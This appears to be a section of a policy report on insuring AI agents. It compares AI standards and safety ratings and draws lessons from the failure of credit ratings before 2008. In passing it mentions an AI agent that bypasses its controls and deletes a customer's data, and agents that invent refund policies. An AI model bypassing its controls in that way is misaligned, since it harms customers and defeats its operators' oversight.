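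Governments could cover losses above what industry can pay. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover the first $500 million or so of losses from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. A similar scheme for AI could require safety measures or contributions in return for government support. Without such conditions, public cover can create moral hazard, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence of this in the US terrorism insurance programme. They still favour agreeing on a scheme in advance, because after September 11 insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that airlines stopped flying and construction projects halted until the government intervened.

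Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme to come last, after companies diversify their providers and form mutual pools, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

### Pricing harm that nobody could pay for

Putting a price on the risk of harms far beyond anyone's ability to pay can't guarantee compensation, but it can still influence what a company does beforehand. Suppose an AI project has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the developer had to pay that amount each year, it would have reason to spend up to as much on removing the risk.

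An insurance premium would be a poor substitute for this charge. If the developer bought $50 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be only $500,000 a year, because it would pay 0.5 percent of the harm. A premium based on that figure could accurately reflect the insurer's risk while including almost none of the danger to everyone else.

Courts could narrow the gap by charging developers for near misses. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and one of Trout's co-authors, proposes larger punitive damages when an accident could have become a catastrophe. If an accident that cost $10 million had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer might be able to pay. But the court would have to estimate that chance with no better data than insurers have. The proposal also conflicts with advice to limit punitive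 damages so that companies can insure their liability more easily.

No institution can insure against human extinction, since nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest that covering smaller losses with related causes may still help control the risk. For example, an insurer that pays when an AI agent bypasses its controls and deletes a customer's data has reason to demand stronger controls, which might also help prevent a far worse loss. The insurer has much less reason to demand safeguards that matter only in disasters large enough to bankrupt it.

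## What today's AI standards and ratings measure

An insurer that wants its customers to adopt stronger controls can choose from several published standards and ratings for AI. Some cover a company's procedures, and others cover how an agent behaves under attack. They may result in a certificate, a grade or a percentage, but none of those described below provides an estimate of expected loss.

### Four standards for companies that use AI

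ISO 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI of any kind. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office, which writes American insurance policy forms. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance on similar topics. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme focuses on cybersecurity, and AIUC-1 focuses on the risks of using AI agents in business. Trout and colleagues regard ISO 42001 and the NIST framework as foundations that STAR for AI and AIUC-1 turn into specific controls.

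| Standard | What it covers | Result | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (2023) | A company's processes for managing AI | Certificate | Probably every five years |
| NIST framework (2023) | Advice on managing AI risk | No certificate | Every few years |
| STAR for AI (2025) | Security controls across the AI supply chain | Certificate | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | A particular agent's safeguards, policies and test results | Certificate | Quarterly |

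Only AIUC-1 requires companies to achieve specified results in standardised tests to be certified. ISO 42001 and STAR for AI require companies to test reliability but don't specify the results they must achieve, and NIST only recommends testing.

Frequent revisions to a standard make it harder to match certificates to losses. Claims take years to accumulate, and if a standard changes every quarter, five years of claims will relate to 20 different versions of it. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large block of controls for voice agents. ISO 42001 needs less revision because it is so general, but for the same reason its certificate reveals little about any particular agent. AIUC could keep some tests fixed so that insurers could compare certificates from different years, although developers might learn to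 pass those tests.

### Invented answers under each standard

The four standards differ most clearly in how they treat a specific failure, such as an agent that invents a refund policy. ISO 42001 does not mention invented answers. Its closest control requires a company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. An airline whose agent answered one in 20 refund questions incorrectly could in principle earn the certificate, as long as its checking procedures met the standard's requirements.

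STAR for AI has a general control for validating outputs, which covers invented answers along with other invalid outputs but prescribes no remedy. NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI calls this problem "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce it.

AIUC-1 is the most demanding of these standards. According to Trout and colleagues, it prescribes safeguards such as filters that check answers against source documents, and citations that users can see. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version. These also include third-party testing for invented answers at least every three months, and a plan for dealing with invented answers that cause customers substantial financial loss.

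LatticeFlow's list gives no pass mark, and an insurer would need one to price the worst agent that could still pass. If the mark were 1 percent wrong answers, an airline with 200,000 refund questions a year could give up to 2,000 wrong answers and keep its certificate. At the claim rate and cost from the earlier example, that would mean up to 100 claims costing a total of C$81,200. The insurer could rely on this estimate only if the test questions resembled those of ordinary customers.

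The amount of testing behind a certificate also varies. UiPath, which sells automation software, reports more than 2,000 test scenarios for three products, compared with 5,835 tests for ElevenLabs. If neither company's agents had failed a test, the upper bound on UiPath's failure rate would be about one in 670, almost three times as high as ElevenLabs's. These bounds are probably too low, since Mindgard notes that many scenarios are versions of the same attack.

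Only six of the 49 AIUC-1 controls on LatticeFlow's list call for third-party testing. The rest mainly concern safeguards, policies, plans and records. The two controls on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse require documented guardrails but no outside test of whether they work. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore better evidence about everyday failures than about the disasters that could bankrupt an insurer.

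### AIUC's several roles

The comparison by Trout and colleagues is the most detailed available here, but it has a conflict of interest because its lead author works for AIUC, which maintains AIUC-1, one of the four standards. Three of the report's authors are AIUC employees according to its disclosure, but four are according to its author list. To limit the problem, Trout and colleagues applied the same questions to every standard, used only the published texts and asked the other co-authors to review the section. They also acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the other standards.

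In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, agrees with Trout and colleagues' report that ISO 42001 certifies a management system rather than an agent's behaviour, and that NIST offers no direct route to certification. But Zeltser also considers who accredits the auditors, which the report's table leaves out. Independent accredited bodies certify against ISO 42001, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so a row on accreditation would have favoured ISO 42001.

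AIUC is also involved at almost every other stage. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) reports that AIUC staff help clients fix gaps in their safeguards before running the tests. Sigman works for Schellman, the firm that audits many of these clients. AIUC then sells insurance to companies that pass. The client chooses the auditor. It also has considerable freedom to choose what the auditor examines, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Zeltser compares the arrangement to companies paying for their own credit ratings, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

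AIUC's founders reply that lax certificates would lose them money, because their own insurance business would suffer when certified agents caused claims. This is a reasonable point, but AIUC bears less of the loss than it suggests. AIUC is a managing general agent, so other insurers pay most or all of the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on keeping losses low. If the commission were 15 percent, a figure invented for illustration, AIUC would earn about $61,000 on the $404,000 premium calculated earlier. If the agent then caused a $10 million loss, the insurer would pay it. AIUC could lose later commission and perhaps the insurer's business, but only after the claim had arrived. It would lose nothing directly if the certified company had not bought insurance.

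Another insurer should examine the audit behind the certificate before giving a discount, though none of this shows that AIUC has certified unsafe agents. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Those results are important because, as Mindgard reports, AIUC has published no procedure for handling certified agents that fail a retest.

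### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

The best evidence for any of these standards would be claims records showing that certified systems have fewer or smaller losses. Trout and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such records, because it covers only what the standards require. AIUC-1 is also very new. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the ElevenLabs policy was the first backed by the certificate. That policy has less than a full year of claims history.

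A useful claims record could take a long time to build. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified companies and 1,000 others, and certification cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 2 percent to 1 percent. The insurer should expect about ten claims from the certified group and 20 from the other. But if certification made no difference, luck would still produce a gap of ten or more claims about 8 percent of the time. So after one year, an insurer with 2,000 AI customers, probably more than any has today, still couldn't be sure that the certificate was worth a discount.

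Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so a lower claim rate among certified companies wouldn't show that the standard had made them safer. An insurer can still charge them less, whatever the reason for the lower rate. But a regulator deciding whether to require the standard needs to know the reason, because forcing careless companies to get certified might not reduce their losses at all.

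Insurers have successfully supported a technical standard before. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to address electrical fire hazards. It later wrote a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code began requiring these devices in 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout and colleagues present this as evidence that such standards save lives. The 27 percent fall can't be credited to a single device, because houses and appliances changed in many other ways over those 23 years. Still, the fires were counted, and there is no comparable count of the answers that AI models invent.

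### Why a high assurance level can raise a premium

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how far others can rely on an audit of a frontier AI developer. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The second requires more non-public information and a broader assessment of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the third and fourth infeasible for now, both technically and organisationally.

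An insurer could use an audit's assurance level to decide how much weight to give it. Actuaries often blend evidence about one customer with the average for similar customers, and they give the customer's own evidence more weight when it is more trustworthy. Suppose the average expected loss is $300,000 a year, and the insurer gives a low-assurance audit a weight of 30 percent and a high-assurance audit a weight of 80 percent. The weights and the auditor's estimates are invented.

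| Auditor's estimate of expected loss | Insurer's estimate after a low-assurance audit | Insurer's estimate after a high-assurance audit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| $800,000 | $450,000 | $700,000 |

A higher level lowers the premium for the safer system and raises it for the more dangerous one. An insurer that gave every company with a high level a discount would undercharge the company with the more dangerous system. The levels could be very useful for pricing, but only if the insurer also had an estimate of the risk itself and the audit stayed current. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

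Graded benchmarks describe a model's behaviour. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts hazardous prompts to a chat model and converts the share of unsafe answers into a grade from poor to excellent. This grade is closer to a failure probability than a certificate is, but an insurer would still need to know how often real users send such prompts and what an unsafe answer costs. The benchmark also doesn't test for other kinds of failure, such as inventing a refund policy.

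### Scores for companies' safety plans

Other ratings assess the companies that build foundation models. In the SaferAI study introduced earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 developers, the documents that set out how each plans to manage catastrophic risks. The 65 criteria were drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

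These percentages measure how fully a company's framework commits it to recognised practices. They are not probabilities of safety, so a company with 34 percent isn't twice as safe as one with 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. A company can also score well for having a danger threshold even if that threshold is far too high.

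The scores can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned it first place. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, write the framework that came third, which is a smaller version of AIUC's problem. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can challenge them.

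Insurers can best use the study as a list of questions to ask companies. A company that has no executive in charge of risk, or no role for internal audit, may deserve a closer look. But nobody has shown how much each missing practice adds to expected losses.

### How much raters disagree

If several raters measured the same risk, their scores should largely agree. ESG ratings, which assess companies' environmental, social and governance performance, show how much raters can disagree even in an established market. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG rating agencies on 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

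If two raters' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.54, about one company in three would be above average for one rater and below average for the other. With a correlation of 0.99, that would happen to about one company in 22. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since credit rating agencies can all make the same mistake.

Berg and colleagues also worked out why the agencies disagreed. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

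- Measurement accounted for 56 percent. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Scope accounted for 38 percent. One agency might include lobbying while another ignored it.
- Weight, or how much each category counted towards the final score, accounted for only 6 percent.

So even if agencies used the same weights, they would still disagree about most companies. Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect, in which a company that scored well in one category tended to score well in others with the same agency. After allowing for the company and the category, the identity of the rater explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores.

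Berg and colleagues give two reasons why credit ratings agree so much more than ESG ratings do. Creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default, and companies' financial reports follow mature standards. Who pays for the ratings doesn't seem to explain the difference, since investors pay for ESG ratings while the rated companies pay for credit ratings. Changing who pays AI auditors might therefore make them more independent without making them agree.

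### The same split in AI ratings

AI raters already disagree about how companies compare. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, another project that scores AI companies, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rated Google DeepMind above Meta.

The most obvious cause is that the assessments considered different evidence. Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks, and Meta's makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. The other two assessments also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards. SaferAI used this wider range of documents for its first ratings in 2024, so even its own scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

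Changing the weights can reorder two companies with similar scores. If Stelling and colleagues had given 40 percent of the weight to how companies treat risks and 20 percent to each of the other three dimensions, Google DeepMind would have scored about 22 percent and Meta 21. But no weighting could have lowered Meta's score to 5 percent, because its lowest score on any of the four dimensions was 15 percent. As with ESG ratings, agreeing on weights would probably achieve little.

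Measurement differences are easier to see in the standards for agents. ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 both bear on whether an agent gives reliable answers, but ISO 42001 covers documented procedures while AIUC-1 includes test results. An airline could do well on one and badly on the other without either auditor making a mistake. The proportions in the ESG study may not carry over to AI, where raters often examine different objects and scope may matter more. Because Stelling and colleagues' study covers only 12 safety frameworks, even a full comparison of raters would give a rough answer.

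This disagreement can weaken the incentive to improve. If Meta spent money on better safety research, its SaferAI score might not change. Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ESG ratings likewise leave companies unsure which improvements investors will reward. Berg (2025) expects disagreement among ESG ratings to persist because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome.

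Broad ratings of AI safety don't predict an outcome that can be checked later, but narrower ratings could. For example, raters could forecast how many insurance claims will be paid per 100,000 refund questions an AI agent answers, and anyone with the claims data could later check which forecasts were right. This rating would apply only to refund agents, so insurers would need many such ratings to cover the market.

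In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggests indicators of exposure for AI agents "without creating a single universal metric". They include the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. Some of these convert directly into money. If the airline's agent can issue at most 20 refunds an hour, each up to C$500, and staff would stop a malfunction within ten hours, it can wrongly pay out no more than C$100,000. Two auditors who read the same settings should agree on the refund limits, but they would have to test how quickly staff stop a malfunction. The C$100,000 doesn't include the cost of a lawsuit over a false promise, which the agent can make without issuing a refund.

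## How credit ratings became a common measure, and how they failed

A credit rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay a debt, and investors eventually find out whether it was right. The same letter scale covers railroads, school districts and national governments, which makes credit ratings the most obvious model for a common measure of AI risk. But bonds with the highest grade helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators contributed heavily to both the success and the failure of ratings by writing them into their rules.

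### From railroad bonds to bank rules

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, which covered only railroads. White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, explains that investors bought ratings in manuals, first from Moody and by 1924 also from Poor's, Standard and Fitch. Subscribers who found a manual unreliable could stop paying for it. The raters worked without standardised company accounts, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require only after its creation in 1934. A rating scale can therefore start before the underlying data are standardised, although no investor yet had to rely on these ratings.

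Bank regulators began to write credit ratings into their rules in the 1930s. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency decided in 1931 that banks had to mark down publicly traded bonds rated below BBB. In 1936 regulators banned banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. A bank could no longer buy such a bond even if it had good private reasons to trust it. Insurance regulators began to require more capital for lower-rated bonds in 1951, and pension regulators did something similar in the 1970s.

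In the early 1970s the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. White gives four possible reasons and doesn't settle on one. Photocopiers may have threatened sales of the agencies' manuals, since investors could copy a friend's. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had frightened bond buyers, so safe issuers had more reason to pay to show they were safe. The agencies may also have belatedly realised that issuers couldn't sell bonds to banks without a rating. Or the change may have had no deeper cause, since information businesses can charge either side of a market, as newspapers charge both readers and advertisers.

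So far, the company being audited usually hires the AI auditor, much as bond issuers pay for their own ratings. This will probably be hard to change because of the photocopier problem. An insurer that paid for an audit of an airline's AI agent would lose much of the benefit if the airline showed the report to competing insurers.

The SEC made ratings even more important in 1975, when it tied the capital that securities firms must hold to the ratings of their bonds. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid, so it created a list of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and put Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch on it. Other regulators adopted the list. The SEC published no formal criteria for joining and admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years. By the end of 2000, mergers had brought the number back to three.

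High ratings were soon worth a great deal to banks, even if banks learned nothing from them, because highly rated securities required less capital. White reports that a bank needed capital equal to 4 percent of the value of ordinary mortgages, but only 1.6 percent for privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank that exchanged $100 million of mortgages for such securities could therefore reduce its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million. Under a 2001 rule, securities rated BBB required five times as much capital as those rated AA or AAA.

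### What made one scale possible

Moody's can attach a dollar amount to each letter grade because it bases its ratings on expected loss, the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment that investors lose in a default. Its benchmarks, as listed by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, require the expected loss over five years on a $1 million bond to be below $16 for the top grade and below $6,050 for a grade seven steps lower. An insurer could use numbers like these directly in a premium formula.

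The agencies also define this scale differently. S&P and Fitch base their ratings on the probability of default alone, while Moody's also considers how much investors would lose in a default. Suppose two bonds each have a 1 percent chance of default, but investors would lose 10 percent of their money on the first and 80 percent on the second. The two bonds carry the same risk under S&P's method, but the second carries eight times as much risk as the first under Moody's. Investors and regulators still tend to treat the agencies' grades as roughly equivalent.

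The scale worked for ordinary bonds because three conditions held, at least roughly. The table compares those bonds with the mortgage securities that later failed and with AI agents.

| Condition | Ordinary bonds | Subprime mortgage securities | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined event | Default on a promised payment | Default on a promised payment | Many kinds of failure, often unrecorded |
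| Many comparable cases | Thousands of issuers with similar promises | Many securities, but all exposed to US house prices | Many agents, but with different tasks and few underlying models |
| A long record of outcomes | Decades | Very little | Less than two policy years for the newer AI policies |

Default is unusually easy to record. A contract specifies what the borrower owes and when, so observers will rarely disagree about whether the borrower paid. The closest equivalent for an AI agent may be a claim that an insurer pays, but whether the insurer pays depends on the insurance policy as well as the agent. With the C$1,000 deductible from the earlier example, the airline's insurer would record no refund claims, however many refund policies the agent invented. Insurers would have to agree on an event that they all record before applying deductibles and limits, such as any customer loss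 above C$500.

Bonds also provide many comparable cases. In 2009 Moody's had ratings on more than 31,000 corporate issues and almost 193,000 government ones. Many borrowers had several issues each, so there were far fewer independent cases, and the same will be true of a thousand agents built on one foundation model. The agents' tasks also differ more than borrowers' promises to repay.

The long record may be the hardest condition for AI to meet, because a developer can replace an agent's model overnight. But even for credit ratings, the record was never enough to confirm the top grade. If investors lose half their money when a bond defaults, an expected loss of $16 in $1 million implies a default probability of about one in 31,000 over five years. By the rule of thumb used earlier for clean tests, an agency would need to see about 94,000 such bonds go five years without a default to be reasonably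 confident that the probability was that low. Agencies could confirm from decades of experience that bonds with low grades defaulted more often than those with high grades, but not that an AAA bond was as safe as its benchmark, so the top of the scale had to rest more on theory.

### Information or permission

In 1999, Partnoy, a law professor, offered a less flattering explanation for the agencies' success. In his view, a rating is largely a "regulatory license" that gives its holder access to a market. If a pension fund may buy only bonds rated A or better, an issuer will pay for an A even if every investor already knows how safe the bond is. An agency could therefore prosper while giving investors very little information.

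Much of the usual evidence fits both explanations. Bond prices move when a major agency changes a rating, possibly because investors have learned something. But as White points out, the new rating also changes who may hold the bond and how much capital its holders need, and that alone could move the price. S&P told users in its standard disclaimer not to rely on its ratings when making investment decisions, even though regulators required many of those users to rely on them.

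A better test is to change a rating's legal status without changing the rating. That happened in February 2003, when the SEC added a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), to the official list. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2009) found that bond yields, which reflect what companies pay to borrow, then moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. Where that rating was one notch better than the other agencies' ratings, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

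Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect of SEC approval came mainly from favourable DBRS ratings and was larger near the line between investment grade and speculative grade, where many rules apply. If investors had simply gained respect for DBRS once the SEC approved it, unfavourable ratings should have raised yields about as much as favourable ones lowered them. The finding is strong evidence that issuers were paying partly for permission. It doesn't establish that permission was worth more than information, because the study measured what official recognition added to a rating's value, not what the rating was worth without it.

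Under New York's hiring-audit law, employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and most published no audit. The bank rules restricted bond buyers, whom regulators supervised, so an issuer without a rating lost access to those buyers. A law that barred hospitals or banks from using uncertified AI agents would probably create demand for certificates in the same way. Strong sales of certificates would then be poor evidence that they predicted losses.

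### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

By the late 1990s the agencies were also applying their scale to a very different product, mortgage-backed securities, and the market for these began to grow rapidly around the end of 2000. A mortgage-backed security pools many home loans and divides the payments among several classes of bond, called tranches. The junior tranches absorb losses first, so the senior ones lose money only if many borrowers default. In a typical structure described by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, 80 percent of the bonds were rated AAA. Banks then bought BBB tranches from many such pools, put them into a new pool called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided up the payments again. This second round turned 76 percent of a pool of BBB bonds into AAA bonds.

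Pooling makes the senior bonds safer only if the loans don't all fail together. The staff give the example of a CDO that holds two $1 bonds, each with a 50 percent chance of default, and issues a senior and a junior $1 tranche. The senior tranche defaults only if both bonds do. The chance of this is 25 percent if the bonds are independent. If they always default together, it is 50 percent, so the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

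The effect is much larger in a larger pool. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal mortgages, each with a 10 percent chance of default. A mortgage in default pays nothing, and the junior tranches absorb the first 30 defaults. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has about one chance in 170 million of losing money. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall and half of the borrowers default, while only 5.6 percent default otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10 percent chance of default, so an analyst who studied every mortgage separately could not tell the two pools apart, but the senior tranche in the second pool loses money one time in ten.

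The agencies modelled correlation but had little experience from which to estimate it, and their models made a nationwide fall in house prices look very unlikely. One Moody's model, introduced in 2003 for loans to borrowers with good credit, simulated 1,250 economic scenarios in which house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Moody's did not begin to phase in a similar model for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, until late 2006, after house prices had stopped rising.

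A bad model was only part of the problem, because one of the three big agencies also often gave AAA ratings to a larger share of a CDO than its model allowed. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data the agency had used to rate 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. On average, the AAA share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed, and 84 percent of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of CDOs where the model was strictest, it allowed 42.6 percent and the agency granted 69.4 percent. Where the model allowed about 85 percent, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different contents ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

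Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments weren't explained by factors that might have justified them, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance. They also found that before April 2007 only 1.4 percent of AAA CDOs met the agency's own default standard for that grade, and most of the others met only the standard for AA. If the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average. In the published version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, as one would expect if the adjustments added error rather than insight.

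In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had drawn a somewhat different lesson, complaining that financial institutions and rating agencies let mathematical models replace judgement. That criticism fits the assumptions about house prices, but in these CDOs human judgement made a flawed model's results worse. An AI auditor that adjusts test results by hand should therefore record the unadjusted score too, so others can later check which score was closer to the losses.

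The ratings collapsed within a few years. White cites International Monetary Fund figures on securities issued from 2005 to 2007 that S&P originally rated AAA. By June 2009, 90 percent of the CDO tranches had lost their AAA rating, and 80 percent had fallen below investment grade. For the simpler mortgage-backed securities, the shares were 63 and 52 percent.

### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

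Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a similar disaster, so their payments alone don't seem to explain the failure. White suggests that the agencies' concern for their reputations kept the conflict of interest in check for about 30 years. Thousands of companies and governments issued ordinary bonds, so no single customer mattered much, and outsiders understood those bonds well enough to notice an absurd rating.

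Mortgage securities had neither protection, because a small number of investment banks brought most of the business and few outsiders could check the results. An agency with 1,000 equal-sized customers loses 0.1 percent of its revenue when one leaves, while an agency with ten loses 10 percent. According to an inquiry by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' combined revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes an S&P employee who wrote in 2006 that the agencies had "a kind of Stockholm syndrome" towards the banks that hired them.

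Audits of foundation models resemble credit ratings of mortgage securities more than ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, because only a handful of developers could hire the auditors and outsiders can see little of what those developers sell. Audits of the many companies that use AI might eventually be more like corporate bond ratings.

Skreta and Veldkamp offer a model in which ratings are inflated even though every agency is honest. Each agency estimates a bond's quality with random error, too low as often as too high. The issuer sees the estimates and pays to publish only the highest. Investors who don't allow for this selection overestimate the bond's quality. The bias grows with the size of the errors, so it stays small as long as bonds are simple and the agencies nearly agree.

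Suppose three agencies rate the same product and their errors follow a bell curve. The most favourable of the three ratings will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Choosing it gains the issuer only 0.17 notches if the typical error is a fifth of a notch, as it might be for an ordinary corporate bond, but 1.7 notches if the typical error is two notches, as it might be for a CDO. This would explain why shopping for ratings did little harm until products became complex, although issuers had always had an incentive to do it.

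The same thing could easily happen to AI audits. Suppose the airline hires three honest testers for its refund agent, and each asks it a different set of 1,000 questions. The agent's true failure rate is 0.5 percent, so each tester should find about five wrong answers, but the report with the fewest will list only about three on average. If the airline shows its insurer only that report, the expected cost of refund claims will look about a third lower than it is. An insurer can guard against this by asking how many testers the airline hired and requiring all their reports.

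White reports that Moody's lost market share in 2007 after it tightened its standards for securities backed by commercial mortgages, which is some direct evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. But shopping can't be the full explanation. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had only hidden bad ratings, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, because the second agency would often have refused the grade. The two agencies often disagreed about how closely defaults were correlated, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of identical size. Each tended to adjust its results upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This behavior looks less like honest error than what the Skreta and Veldkamp model describes, and publishing every rating wouldn't fix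 it.

More competition may also have made ratings worse, though critics had long wanted someone to challenge Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. The two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely correlated with the yields investors demanded, and predicted default less well. Fitch's growth only coincided with these changes, so something else could have contributed to them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that competition among AI auditors will produce more informative reports, as it can in Lizzeri's model of certifiers. The effect of competition depends partly on whether auditors compete to inform insurers or to please the companies that hire them.

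### How wrong the ratings were

Credit ratings could still be useful despite their failure in mortgage securities. In its 2008 annual report, Moody's pointed out that over 80 years, across many types of debt, borrowers with lower ratings had consistently defaulted more often than those with higher ones. No AI rating has a comparable record. White accepts the pattern but doubts that it proves much, because an agency could produce it by copying investors' views from bond prices. Even a ranking copied from the market, though, would help a small investor who couldn't do the analysis. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends the agencies partly by arguing that their rating scale gives the world a common language for comparing risks.

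The agencies have been much better at ranking borrowers than at reacting to bad news. They kept Enron's bonds at investment grade until five days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001, and Lehman Brothers' short-term debt at investment grade until the morning of its bankruptcy in 2008. The agencies say they try to look beyond temporary ups and downs, and White notes that investors like stable ratings because a downgrade can force them to sell. The agencies have been slow since at least the 1930s, before issuers began paying for ratings, so those payments didn't cause the slowness. Slow updates would be a more serious fault in ratings of AI agents, which can change completely within weeks.

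Even the mortgage ratings look less terrible when measured by losses instead of downgrades. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that privately issued mortgage-backed securities originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average by the end of 2013, and that the subprime ones did particularly well. A bond can be downgraded without losing much value, since even a small expected loss is too much for AAA. The sample doesn't include CDOs, which were downgraded far more often.

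A loss of 2.3 percent may be acceptable for an investment, but it far exceeds Moody's benchmark for its top grade. On a $1 million bond, the loss is $23,000, about 1,400 times the $16 that the benchmark allowed and almost four times the limit for the grade seven steps lower. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers five years and many of the securities were older, but a few extra years can't explain so large a gap. Investors who had trusted the benchmark and held little capital against these bonds could be seriously harmed by a modest loss. An AI insurer that set its reserves by a similarly precise score would face the same risk.

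### What the 2010 reform changed

Congress had already tried twice to improve the agencies. After Enron it ordered a study, and in 2006 it passed a law that opened the official list to more firms. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013) points out that the post-Enron action didn't stop the agencies from giving AAA ratings to poor securities. The 2006 law took effect in June 2007, too late to matter, and it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

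The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. Banks must now judge for themselves whether a borrower has adequate capacity to repay. For mortgage securities and similar products, US bank regulators replaced ratings with formulas that take account of the underlying loans and how much loss the junior tranches can absorb. This is close to White's recommendation that regulators still insist on safe bonds but let a bank take advice from anyone, provided it could defend its choice to an examiner.

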